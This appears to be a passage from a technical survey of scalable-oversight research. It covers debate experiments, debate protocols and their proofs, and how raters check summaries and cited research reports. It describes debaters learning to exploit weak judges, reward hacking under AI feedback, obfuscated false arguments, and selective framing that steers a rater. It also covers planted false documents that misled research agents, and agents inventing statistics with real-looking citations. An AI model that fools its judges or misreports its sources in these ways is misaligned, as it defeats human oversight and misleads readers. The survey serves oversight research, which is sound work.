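Many of these experiments used a model instead of a human judge because models are cheaper. But people and models don't always respond to debate the same way. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using claims about 10 scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. They hid no text from the judges. They chose judges so that about half started with a true general belief about the subject and half with a false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim.

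Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy didn't help, as accuracy was 51.3% before it and 48.8% after. The gain from debate was modest, because the judges started below the 50% they would have scored by guessing and finished not far above it. Each person saw only one debate. When several people's verdicts were combined, with some weighted more than others, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

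Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance. Most of the other tests showed no gain comparable to the one for people. Carro and colleagues therefore doubt that developers can safely leave the judging to weaker models. Khan and colleagues' results support this doubt, since human judges scored 12 points higher than models on debates about hidden stories.

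*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) objects that hiding a text is a poor way to imitate a gap in ability. It is concerned with judges who have all the information but can't follow an expert's reasoning. The objection matters less for summaries, where the rater's main problem is that they haven't read the text.

Jiang and colleagues' alternative to debate may still be useful. Two models that disagree look for the exact point in dispute, and each can adopt the other's answer. The judge then sees what they agreed on or where they still disagree. On expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate. For a summary, such an exchange could settle whether Crane ever defends himself and leave the rater with only the harder question of whether the error matters. But the method relies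 on both models trying to find the truth, which Jiang and colleagues say they assume. Two models that have misread the same chapter could also agree on a mistake without the rater seeing any objection.

In the experiments described so far, the advocates were people or models that researchers had only prompted to debate. The original proposal was to train models by rewarding them for winning, which gives them far more opportunity to discover what fools the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares this with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts replace human ones. Accuracy under ordinary RLAIF eventually collapsed as the model learned to exploit the judge, while accuracy under debate training reached a higher peak and stayed there through many training steps.

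This would be particularly useful for summaries, because a developer who has only raters' verdicts, and not the right answers, can't tell when accuracy begins to fall and training should stop. But debate training still produced lower accuracy than rewarding correct answers directly, and the researchers haven't shown that it works where nobody can check the answers.

Other training results are less reassuring. Carro and colleagues describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training debaters with a weaker judge raised accuracy in mathematics. The debaters also learned to exploit the judge, so having an opponent evidently doesn't always prevent exploitation.

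### From a two-option question to a summary

None of these experiments asked judges to evaluate a summary. A QuALITY question has one right and one wrong answer, and the researchers picked questions on which readers agreed. A summary makes many claims and leaves out others. The book summaries in *FABLES* contained about 24 claims each, and even the best model's summaries averaged roughly two that annotators didn't accept as faithful.

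This makes it hard to assign the advocates' positions. If they debate whether a summary is completely accurate, the side that says no will nearly always deserve to win, and the verdict won't distinguish good summaries from bad ones. They could instead debate whether it deserves a 5 or a 3 out of 7, but then they may agree on every fact and differ only on how serious the errors are, which no passage in the book settles.

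Comparing two summaries again gives the judge a choice between two options, and it matches the comparisons raters make to train a reward model. One advocate defends each summary and looks for flaws in the other. But neither advocate gains from mentioning an error that both summaries contain. If both summaries of *In an Instant* call Vance Oz's brother, an advocate who corrects this hurts its own side as much as its opponent's. Summaries by the same model may well share such errors, and training would then not remove them.

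A debate could also be about a single critique. For example, the critic says that Ruth wasn't in London, and the summary's defender either accepts this or gives evidence against it. This version is closest to the experiments with stories, and the rater can judge it from a few passages. But Michael and colleagues' sessions averaged about 1,000 words per question. At that length, debating 24 claims would take 24,000 words, or 1 to 2.5 hours of reading at the pace Bowman and colleagues assumed, so the critic would have to choose a few claims to dispute.

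Evidence is also harder to find in a longer text. Khan and colleagues found that poor quotes from the advocate for the right answer contributed to 67% of the mistaken verdicts in debates, even though the median story was only about 7,000 tokens long. The novels in *FABLES* were about 17 times as long. In 26% of the mistaken verdicts, the right answer was hard to show with quotes. This problem would probably be more common with a summary's themes and emphasis than with questions about a plot.

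Undisputed claims are also hard to judge. In a debate about one question, both advocates concentrate on the same few passages, and a judge can reasonably penalize a side for not answering a direct challenge. But if a critic disputes four of a summary's 24 claims, the rater also has to decide whether to trust the other 20. The critic may have checked them and found nothing wrong, missed an error, or decided that four objections were enough to win.

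## How little of a text a judge needs to read in theory

Two advocates have read the mystery about Judge Pell and disagree about how many of its 200 sections contain an interview by Inspector Amis. Advocate A counts 31 and advocate B counts 30. A judge who has not read the book needs to read only one section to find out which advocate made a mistake.

The judge asks both advocates for their counts in sections 1–100 and in sections 101–200. An advocate's two counts have to add up to the total, so advocates with different totals must differ on at least one half. The judge picks a half where they differ, asks them to divide it again, and continues until one section is left. With invented numbers, it could go like this:

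| Halving | Sections where the counts differ | A's count | B's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101–200 | 17 | 16 |
| 2 | 101–150 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 126–150 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 126–138 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 133–138 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 133–135 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 133–134 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 134 | 1 | 0 |

The judge then reads section 134, which takes about 2.5 minutes at the pace of Wu and colleagues' raters. If Amis interviews someone there, B made the mistake; otherwise, A did. Eight halvings are enough to narrow any book of up to 256 sections to a single section, and a book twice as long needs only one more. A judge who chose a section at random would have had a 1 in 200 chance of finding this one.

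Finding A's mistake does not prove that B's total is right, since the true number could be 25. The judge can accept B's total only by assuming that at least one advocate is honest and knows the count for every part of the book. That advocate's counts are then right at every step, so the other advocate's count is wrong for each half the judge follows and for the section the judge finally reads.

The method also assumes that the claim splits into parts in a way everyone accepts, and that the judge can decide each part by reading only that part. Adding up interviews meets both conditions fairly well, but many other statements in a summary do not.

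### What the theorems prove

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei studied which questions a judge with limited computing power could settle by following a debate. Their judge works in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They proved that for any problem in the class PSPACE, some such judge can reach the right answer through a debate of polynomial length if both sides play optimally. PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

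This works because the debaters can keep halving the part of the computation in dispute. One debater states what the computer's memory would contain halfway through, and the opponent picks the half that contains a mistake. They repeat this until the judge has a single step to check, which takes 40 halvings for a computation of a trillion steps.

This theorem does not show that a rater can read less of the text. Reading a whole novel takes time proportional to its length, so a polynomial-time judge can read all of it. The honest debater, however, may need an exponential amount of computation.

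*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers computations of T steps, some of which require a human judgment. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only on the order of T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments the judge needs does not grow with T. The paper gives the example of training a model to write legal contracts, where a rater would see a small, fixed number of sentences however long the contract was.

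One of their protocols uses halving. Another uses *cross-examination*, in which one debater writes out every step, the opponent points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. In the dispute about interviews, A would mark each of the 200 sections yes or no, and B would point to section 134. The judge can also question a separate copy of a debater that has not seen the rest of the debate, which makes it harder to keep a lie consistent.

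The main condition is that debaters can write out a complete argument that a person could check if they read all of it. Debaters must also be able to predict human judgments very accurately.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version of their result for judgments on which people disagree. Suppose a debater reviewing studies of caffeine and learning leaves one out as flawed, and states a probability of 3/4 that a person would see a clear flaw in it. If the opponent objects, the judge asks raters and checks whether about three quarters of them see the flaw.

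In this version, if the probabilities of the individual judgments shift by some amount, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most K times as much. The number of judgments required grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. For K = 1, the published formula requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step for a verdict that is right at least 60% of the time. The team presumably chose the constants to keep the proof simple, and a practical version might need far fewer judgments.

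The work closest to the rater's problem is by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*. They define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits, or yes-or-no values, that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. The count includes bits of the source and bits of the debaters' messages. They prove three main results:

- If the answer depends on all n bits of the source, the judge must inspect at least log₂ n bits.
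- If a circuit of s simple logic gates can compute the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough.
- The questions that a judge can decide with a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This is PSPACE with the addition of a hint of limited length for each size of input, and it contains everything that debates of polynomial length can decide.

In the dispute about interviews, the source is 200 yes-or-no values, so the judge must inspect at least 8 bits. A circuit that counts those values would need roughly 1,000 gates, so 13 bits would be enough. Ten of those bits only identify where the opponent claims to have found an error. The other three concern the disputed step, and the judge would need to open at most two sections of the novel to check them.

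Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a judge needs around 20 queries for a source of a million bits, which is close to the minimum. Harder questions can need more, but the upper limit is only 33 even for a question that takes a circuit of a billion gates to compute. Letting the judge choose places at random would lower the minimum by no more than about three queries.

These numbers are easy to misread because a bit is much less text than a passage. A 100,000-word novel takes up about five million bits, of which a judge must in theory read at least 23, or roughly three letters, and nobody can judge a summary from three letters. The bound applies to reading only if each bit is already the answer to a question such as "Is there an interview in this section?", and a person can answer that question from the section alone.

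The proof also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never misreads anything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debates between real language models need so few queries. The theorems don't cover an honest advocate who misses the best evidence, as some of Khan and colleagues' advocates did.

### Errors that neither side can locate

Halving stops working if the honest advocate knows that a claim is false but cannot tell which half contains the error. Suppose each interview appears in a different section, and B knows the total only because Amis mentions in the last chapter that he held 30. When A claims 31 and gives a count for each half, B knows that one of the counts is wrong but has to guess which. The judge will probably read a section that A described correctly.

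An *obfuscated argument* is a false argument whose error neither side can locate. In the standard example, which Beth Barnes described in 2020, a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. A computer can quickly tell that the number is not prime, but no known method can quickly find its factors. The opponent therefore knows that at least one of the claims about the ranges is false, but neither debater can tell which.

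*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that obfuscated arguments arose unplanned in earlier debate experiments. The 2023 protocols avoid the problem by making the debater write out the whole argument, which can be very long. In the 2025 protocol, the debaters expand only the parts they dispute, and the opponent does not have to find the error.

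In the protocol, a *prover* splits a claim into parts, and an *estimator* states how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part, claims that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and splits that part again. The prover gains if the estimator's new probabilities are inconsistent with the old one in the predicted direction, and loses if they are inconsistent in the other direction. At the last level, a person's judgment replaces the new probabilities.

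In the prime-number example, suppose the prover divides the possible factors up to the square root into ten ranges. The estimator replies that exactly one range contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. This fits the estimator's view that the number is not prime. Whichever range the prover picks probably contains no factor, so the estimator's probability is wrong by only 0.1. If the prover divides that range into ten again, the error falls to 0.01, so a prover who cannot locate the flaw gains almost nothing.

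This works only if true arguments are still rewarded, which requires *stability*. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if the final answer changes with probability at most ρε whenever each part has probability at most ε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two thirds of the studies support the claim, a quarter of those, or a sixth of the total, would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. If the claim is that something never happens in 200 sections, a single error is enough to overturn it, so ρ is 200.

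The theorem makes two promises about an argument with d levels:

- If the prover knows the answer to every part and the argument is stable, an honest prover can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- Whatever the prover does, there is an estimator with moderately more computing power that limits the prover's average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly.

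A prover therefore does best in the long run by answering correctly, though the judge may still be wrong about a particular question. The estimator's work also rises with the number of parts in each split, by a factor of 64 for two parts and over a billion for ten. The paper's July 2026 revision corrects an error in its main theorem with a new definition of stability.

The estimator can defeat an unstable argument that is false, but it may also defeat one that is true. A rater using the protocol could therefore reject a correct statement that Crane never leaves the garden.

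*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem, with a guarantee for each individual question. The opponent picks parts of the argument at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each part matters to the conclusion. If the claim is false, the opponent exposes it with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of levels in the argument. For an argument with three levels, each taking a majority vote among 99 parts with a ρ of 4, the opponent catches a lie at least once in 64 attempts on average, while checking everything would mean judging about 970,000 parts. The opponent can also object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and the argument then loses even if it is true.

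Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it uses only human judgments and no information about how people reach them. Their limit includes the opponent's own checks as well as the judge's. A single book is a favorable case because a model can read all 200 sections and find the error itself, so the judge still has to read only one. Obfuscation is a greater danger when even the models cannot tell whether the individual parts are right.

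The judge may not need an opposing model if the claim is stable, meaning that a small share of wrong judgments would not change the answer. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) questions whether two debating models will have equal abilities and whether one of them will be truthful. It shows that a single model can prove a stable claim to a judge who makes spot checks. If the answer depends on every judgment, the judge may have to check them all.

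Suppose a summary says that Amis appears in most of the novel, and its defender lists 134 of the 200 sections. If the claim is false, at least 34 of those are wrong. A rater who checks ten of them at random, which takes about 25 minutes, has a 95% chance of finding a mistake.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that because raters make mistakes, each extra check also gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected. If a rater wrongly rejects 5% of correct sections and one rejection is enough to reject the claim, the rater would reject a true claim about 40% of the time over ten checks.

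### From counts to motives

The count of interviews is close to the ideal case, but the advocates must agree on what an interview is. If Amis has tea with the housekeeper, Mrs. Bray, in section 134 and asks about her keys, readers could reasonably disagree about whether that counts. The 2023 protocol for uncertain judgments would let the advocates predict what share of raters would call it an interview. A factual source can be easier. If a safety report has a separate entry marking each of 200 factories as passed or failed, the judge can settle a dispute about the number of failures by reading one entry.

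For some counts, the judge has to read more than the section where the halving ends. If the advocates disagree about how often Ruth lies to Amis, the halving could end at her alibi in chapter 5, which looks true unless the judge also reads her admission in chapter 31. An honest advocate can supply that second scene.

An ambiguous sentence causes the same problem. Suppose the advocates dispute how many sections of *Pride and Prejudice* contain a marriage proposal. Halving could lead the judge to the invitation to dance that Wu and colleagues' model mistook for a proposal. Without the rest of the chapter, the judge might well make the same mistake and rule against the honest advocate.

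One remedy is to make the parts larger. If the mystery's 40 chapters were the smallest units, six halvings would be enough, but the judge would then spend about 12 minutes reading five sections at the end instead of reading one. In the 2023 theorems, the judge's time grows with the length of text needed for a single judgment. If understanding a sentence requires the whole novel, the judge saves no time. In a factual report, the missing context might be an appendix that defines "failed" in an unusual way.

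There is some evidence that this is a problem in practice. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

A character's motive is even harder to judge. Suppose the summary says that Ruth lied to protect Strand, and an advocate objects that she lied because she was afraid of being suspected. If she explains herself in chapter 31 and the book gives no reason to doubt her, the judge may need to read only that page. If the novel never states her reason, the advocates may agree about what happens in every scene and disagree only about what the scenes together show about her motive.

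The theorems do not cover that disagreement. In Li and colleagues' model, everyone accepts a simple rule for combining the parts before the debate begins. Addition works for interviews, but there is no such rule for motives. Twenty scenes with Ruth may each fit both explanations, so reading any one of them would not help the judge choose. Every part of the argument may be true and the conclusion still wrong, unlike in an obfuscated argument, where one part is false and nobody can find it. Asking what share of readers would accept an explanation doesn't help, because those readers would need to know the whole book. The same difficulty arises with a factual report if the advocates agree on which factories failed but disagree about whether staff cuts caused the failures.

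A judgment of importance, such as whether leaving out the clerk's drowning is a serious omission, may involve no factual disagreement to trace. Zhang and colleagues exclude statements without a definite truth value from their model, and such judgments may be among them.

The advocates could agree on a substitute test for importance. For example, an omitted event could count as important if Amis's explanation of the crime depends on it, or an omitted finding if one of the report's recommendations relies on it. The judge could check either by reading a page or two. But the guarantee would then apply to the substitute test, and an event that changes how readers see Ruth could fail that test and still be essential to the novel.

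Debate can distort a rater's sense of emphasis even when both advocates tell the truth. Holland, Zhu and Xue (*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, 2026) note that even when the verdict is correct, advocates can choose which true statements to present, how to frame them and in what order. In their mathematical model, a debater can use this choice to convey information about a separate question, a little in each round, and still win the debate. A rater who has just settled a dispute about interviews knows the novel mainly through the passages the advocates chose, and could easily conclude that it is mostly about police work.

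## Reports that draw on hundreds of documents

A report by an AI research agent is harder to judge than a summary of a novel because its source is a collection of documents rather than a single, fixed text. The deep research modes of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, for example, search the web to answer a question, read many of the pages they find and write a report with citations. The rater has no time to read those pages, may not know which ones the agent read without citing them, and cannot see what the search missed.

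Suppose, as an invented example, that a report for a school board contains the sentence "Most studies find that starting school later improves grades" and cites three studies. The rater needs to answer three separate questions:

1. Do the cited studies support the sentence?
2. Are those studies reliable?
3. Do they represent all the research on the subject?

The three studies may show better grades, as the report states, but have tested only 20 pupils each. Or the studies may be excellent, while ten equally good ones found no change. Quotes from the cited studies help mainly with the first question.

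### How a research agent builds a report

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes how open-source research systems usually divide the work among several agents. A planner turns the question into an outline. Searchers query a search engine and shorten the pages it returns. Researchers combine this material into notes with citations. An *orchestrator*, the agent that directs the others, assembles the final report from the notes, though in some systems a separate agent drafts the chapters.

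Each step can introduce its own kind of error, as in the report for the school board:

| Agent | What it works from | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The question | It plans a section on benefits but none on studies that found no effect |
| Searcher | Web pages | It copies "grades rose by 5%" but not the next sentence, which says the gain vanished within a year |
| Researcher | Snippets and summaries of pages | It merges a finding about sleep with one about grades |
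| Orchestrator | Notes | It turns "may improve" into "improves", or attaches the wrong citation |

The orchestrator often receives only the notes, so it can repeat a false one, much as Wu and colleagues' model repeated errors in its input summaries. The planner's error is the hardest for a rater to notice, because the report will leave out studies that no agent searched for even if every later agent does its job perfectly.

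### Tracing mistakes to individual agents

Hirsch and colleagues tested three leading open-source systems on 20 research questions. They sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question and had a model, GPT-5 mini, compare each sentence with what the agent had received:

1. The model looks for passages in the agent's input that support the sentence. If they do not fully support it, the sentence counts as a hallucination.
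2. It sets aside any passages that came without a citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent has relied on uncited input.
3. It checks the sentence's own citations. The sentence fails if it has none, or if they do not cover the evidence it needs.

This test assumes that the agent's input is correct, so an agent that accurately copies a false note passes. To find where an error in the final report came from, the researchers first test the agent that wrote the report. If it passes, they test the agent that supplied its evidence, and so on until they find a mistake or reach the original page.

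| System | Final-report sentences supported by their citations | Researchers' sentences with a mistake | Orchestrator's sentences with a mistake | Final-report errors traced to the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 70.8% | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 46.6% | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 50.0% | 92.5% | 100% |

Searchers that shortened one document at a time did best, with mistakes in 1% to 15% of their output. When AI-Q's searcher summarized all the results of a query together, 62% of its output had mistakes. Combining documents seems to cause many of these mistakes, although the systems also used models of different strength for different jobs.

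The last column probably overstates the orchestrators' responsibility, because the tracing works backward from the report and stops at the first mistake. If an orchestrator drops a citation from a sentence that was already false in the notes, the orchestrator is blamed and the earlier error isn't counted.

About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. In TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, 95% were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a real page that did not contain it. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, so a rater has no document to open.

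Graduate students labeled 50 sentences from AI-Q to check GPT-5 mini's verdicts. Two students judged each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The model's label matched the students' label 76% of the time, so small differences between agents mean little, but most differences in the table are large.

In another test, AI-Q's orchestrator received the original snippets instead of the researchers' notes. On 50 questions, the share of supported sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the report's overall quality score barely changed. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information worked about as well. The standard errors were 3 to 4 percentage points, so the size of both gains is uncertain. By contrast, Ou and Lapata found that replacing summaries with passages made summaries of novels worse. Facts in a research report may depend less on context than scenes in a novel do.

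### How often a cited page supports the claim

Three larger evaluations measured how often citations support the claims attached to them. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared research agents from OpenAI, Perplexity, Google and Qwen. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models write cited reports. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) studied investment reports on large American companies. Models did most of the checking in all three.

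| Evaluation | Sample | Who checked | Claims the citation supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 100 questions, four commercial agents | A model, after the team adjusted its instructions to match three experts' scores on 120 reports | 55–71%, counting only full support |
| Haque and colleagues | 25 companies, four commercial agents, reports modeled on those of two financial firms | Models | 41–86% |
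| Onweller and colleagues | 130 questions, 11 commercial and three open models | A model, after people reviewed 50 to 100 verdicts | 39–77% for commercial models, 24–51% for open ones |

Haque and colleagues write in their discussion that 10% to 20% of claims cannot be verified from their citations, but their detailed results range from 14% for OpenAI's agent on one set of reports to 59% for Grok's on the other. These figures include both claims that were missing from the cited page and claims whose links were too general, changed over time or did not open.

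The percentages are not directly comparable across studies. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so they may count some sentences as unsupported that the citation was not meant to cover. Hirsch and colleagues also count a sentence as a failure if it needs a citation and has none, which is one reason their figures are lower.

A claim can also be true when its citation does not support it. One financial report stated that Britain's competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the cited government page gave the date as 3 November. Another report gave the right price for Synopsys's takeover of Ansys but cited a press release at an address that had apparently never existed. A third was right about the number of Amazon shares, but the cited page didn't mention it. A rater who followed the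 links would find no support for any of these claims and would need another document to learn that the last two were true.

Professional analysts' reports also fail some of these checks. Haque and colleagues had a model search the web for evidence on claims in one firm's reports, which often lacked citations. The model found support for 76% of the claims, could not verify 19% and marked 5% as wrong. Some of the supposed errors came from rounding or conflicting evidence, so the model's results needed checking too.

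A quick look at the cited page is unlikely to reveal these problems. Onweller and colleagues found that, for commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that the models mixed up facts as they gathered more material. A long list of citations therefore does not show that a report is accurate.

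### How long people need to check a report

People can check citations by hand, but they usually check only a small sample. For *DEER* (2025), a test of research agents, two people with master's-level knowledge of a report's field each checked 100 claims against the cited pages and discussed their disagreements. They judged only whether the page explicitly supported the claim and treated the website's trustworthiness as a separate question.

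In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) gave experts the harder job of judging claims against the wider research literature. They point out that a cited paper can support a claim and still be outdated, disputed or selected to favor one side. The experts were PhD students who had published in the relevant field, and they proposed the research questions and chose the reports they felt most confident judging.

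A quarter of the claims the experts checked were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers had altered four out of every five test claims to make them wrong or unsupported, and the rest were supported. Working without help, the experts judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. If each claim counted equally, someone who rejected everything would have scored 80%. The experts' score would then mean that they accepted at least about 24% of the altered claims, even if they rejected every supported one.

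The experts then reviewed evidence from AI agents that disagreed with the existing verdicts. Each agent had to give reasons for its verdict, and an expert decided whether they were better than the reasons already on record. After four rounds, accuracy on the test claims reached 90.9%. The experts did much better when they had a specific objection to assess, which is encouraging for the use of critiques. But the agents also became more capable each round, so some of the gain may have come from following better advice.

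Checking a whole report is probably slow. The students in Hirsch and colleagues' study took about ten minutes to check each sentence, even though the researchers had collected the agent's input for them. Fan and colleagues counted an average of 109 pairs of claims and cited pages in reports by OpenAI's agent. At ten minutes per pair, checking them all would take about 18 hours, longer than the 12 hours Wu and colleagues' raters needed for a novel. Reading the report, at roughly 5,200 words, would take 15 to 30 minutes.

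Other tasks take even longer. Haque and colleagues found that each expert needed tens of hours to grade the quality of one investment report. Huang and colleagues note that verifying a single claim against the literature can take hours. No published study seems to have timed people checking the same research reports with and without a critic, so the time a critic would save is unknown.

### When the cited document is false

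A rater can confirm that a page supports a claim and still accept a falsehood, because the page may be wrong. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested this with 100 research questions. They chose a false conclusion for each question and checked by hand that it was false. A model then wrote supporting documents in the style of research papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts. The researchers added these documents to the pages that two open-source research systems could search, and ran each system with three models.

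Without the false documents, no report adopted the false conclusion. With one, 54.7% of reports adopted it on average. Adding more made little difference, and the rate peaked at 61.0% with three. A model judged whether each report endorsed the conclusion, and its judgments matched those of two human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300 reports.

Documents that looked authoritative misled the agents more often. With three false documents, 61.0% of reports adopted the false conclusion when the documents looked like research papers, compared with 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. Timing had a larger effect, with a rate of 40.5% when the documents were present from the start and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. Google's commercial agent, which received the documents as files alongside its usual web search, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports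 with one document and 54% with three.

The researchers put false documents within the agents' reach, so these rates don't show how often agents are misled on the open web. The results still show why a correct citation gives no protection against a false source. The link can work, the page can be relevant, and the report can interpret the quoted words correctly. All the evaluations of citation support described above would count such a claim as supported.

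The models could recognize the documents as false when judging them was their only task. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web access had all rejected, including the three models that ran the research systems. A critic that examines each important document separately might therefore catch errors that the same model accepts while writing a report.

The researchers tried something similar with one of the two systems, which had adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of reports, depending on the model. Adding a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim reduced that rate to between 20% and 58%. Instructing the first agent to verify its evidence reduced it to between 37% and 57%. For one model, using both remedies worked slightly worse than either alone. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could find the false document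 again. A critic that searches elsewhere would have a better chance of finding contrary evidence.

A rater can also consider who published a document. Haque and colleagues sorted cited websites into high-trust ones, such as the American securities regulator and Reuters, and low-trust ones, such as X. Between 55% and 88% of citations went to high-trust sites, depending on the agent and the set of reports. A rater can use such a list quickly, but its ratings apply to publishers, not individual documents.

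### What one report cannot show about the collection

A report can misrepresent the research by citing only one side, even if every citation is correct and every cited document is reliable. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit and Laban, 2025) audited AI search engines and research agents and found that both often gave one-sided answers to debatable questions. Research agents were less overconfident and could cite evidence more thoroughly, but they remained highly one-sided. Their citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%.

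Fan and colleagues describe a related problem, in which an agent relies on a few documents and repeats their content in different sections. A rater may mistake the repetition for agreement among many documents. Counting the different documents that support a conclusion would expose this, but would not show whether other documents contradict it.

Comparing two reports on the same question can reveal some omissions. For *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 360 reports from nine systems on 40 research tasks. One of their examples involves two reports on older consumers in Japan. The first forecasts total spending and tests how much the forecast depends on its assumptions. The second divides the market into groups, such as active retirees and people living alone. Each omits something useful that the other contains, and a rater who saw only one report could easily miss the omission.

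In *CompareDR*, a model judge compares pairs of reports and requests checks of claims that could affect its verdict. The judge matched people's overall preferences on 69 of 80 pairs. But people can prefer the better of two reports without knowing whether either represents the available evidence. Two agents that use the same search engine may also miss the same documents.

### Checking a claim about "most studies"

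The claim that most studies find better grades when school starts later shows how much a critic would have to supply. The three cited studies could all support the claim and still leave open what most studies find. A critic who quotes two studies that found no effect doesn't refute it either, since "most" allows for exceptions. The rater needs a count of the relevant studies, and the critic would have to provide:

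- a rule for which studies count, such as those that compared grades before and after a school moved its start by at least 30 minutes;
- a record of the search, including the databases, the search terms, the date and the reasons for excluding studies;
- a list of every study that meets the rule, with its result, a supporting quote and a link;
- a note of any studies that use the same pupils, so that the rater does not count the same evidence twice.

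Suppose the critic lists 40 studies, of which 26 found better grades and 14 did not. The rater can check the arithmetic in a minute and open a few of the studies to see whether the critic described them correctly. If the critic misread six of the 26, the count would be 20 on each side, and the claim that most studies found better grades would be wrong.

Suppose eight of the 26 positive studies used the same pupils. Counting them as one leaves 19 positive studies out of 33. That is still a majority, but adding five missing studies that found no effect would reduce it to exactly half. The rater could read all 40 listed studies without discovering those five. A second critic, rewarded for finding omissions, could search independently and add them to the list. The rater would then only need to check that each new study meets the rule and found no effect.

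A recent systematic review, in which researchers have searched for and assessed all the studies on a question, could save much of this work. One quote from the review might support the claim about most studies. The rater would still have to check whether the review's search was thorough, whether its rule for including studies fits the claim, and whether newer studies have changed the result. For example, a review of American high schools would not justify a claim about schools in general.

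If nobody can supply a count, the agent could change the sentence to "Three studies found that starting school later improved grades." The rater could check that with three quotes, although readers might still assume the three studies are typical. Even with a full count, the rater would have to decide whether a study of 20 pupils should weigh as much as one of 20,000. The count would also leave out any studies that researchers never published, perhaps because they found no effect.

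## Whether critiques replace reading or move trust to the critic

A rater who opens only a few of the 40 studies on a critic's list has to trust that the critic is right about the rest and has left none out. Every kind of help described so far requires some such trust. How much harm this does depends on how raters judge when the critic is wrong. A critique *replaces reading* if raters still reach the right verdict in those cases, and it *moves trust* if their verdicts follow the critic whether it is right or wrong.

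Here, the critic counts as right about a summary if its critiques point to the correct verdict. It can go wrong by objecting to a sound summary or by failing to mention a serious flaw in a bad one. A false objection at least gives the rater a specific claim to look up.

### What average accuracy hides

Suppose the critic is right about a share q of the summaries. Raters judge a share a of those correctly, and a share b of the ones the critic gets wrong. Their overall accuracy is then

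accuracy = q·a + (1 − q)·b

One hypothetical rater always follows the critic, so a is 1 and b is 0. Another weighs the evidence, occasionally rejecting a good critique but often catching a bad one. For this second rater, a is 0.95 and b is 0.6.

| Rater | Accuracy if the critic is right 90% of the time | Accuracy if the critic is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the critic | 0.90 | 0.60 |
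| Weighs the evidence | 0.915 | 0.81 |

With the better critic, the raters are only 1.5 points apart, so an experiment with 1,000 verdicts from each could easily miss the difference. Yet in the 100 or so cases where the critic was wrong, the follower would get every verdict wrong and the other rater would get about 60 right. Average accuracy with a good critic therefore can't show whether critiques replace reading. Researchers have to measure b separately, on cases where they know the critic is wrong.

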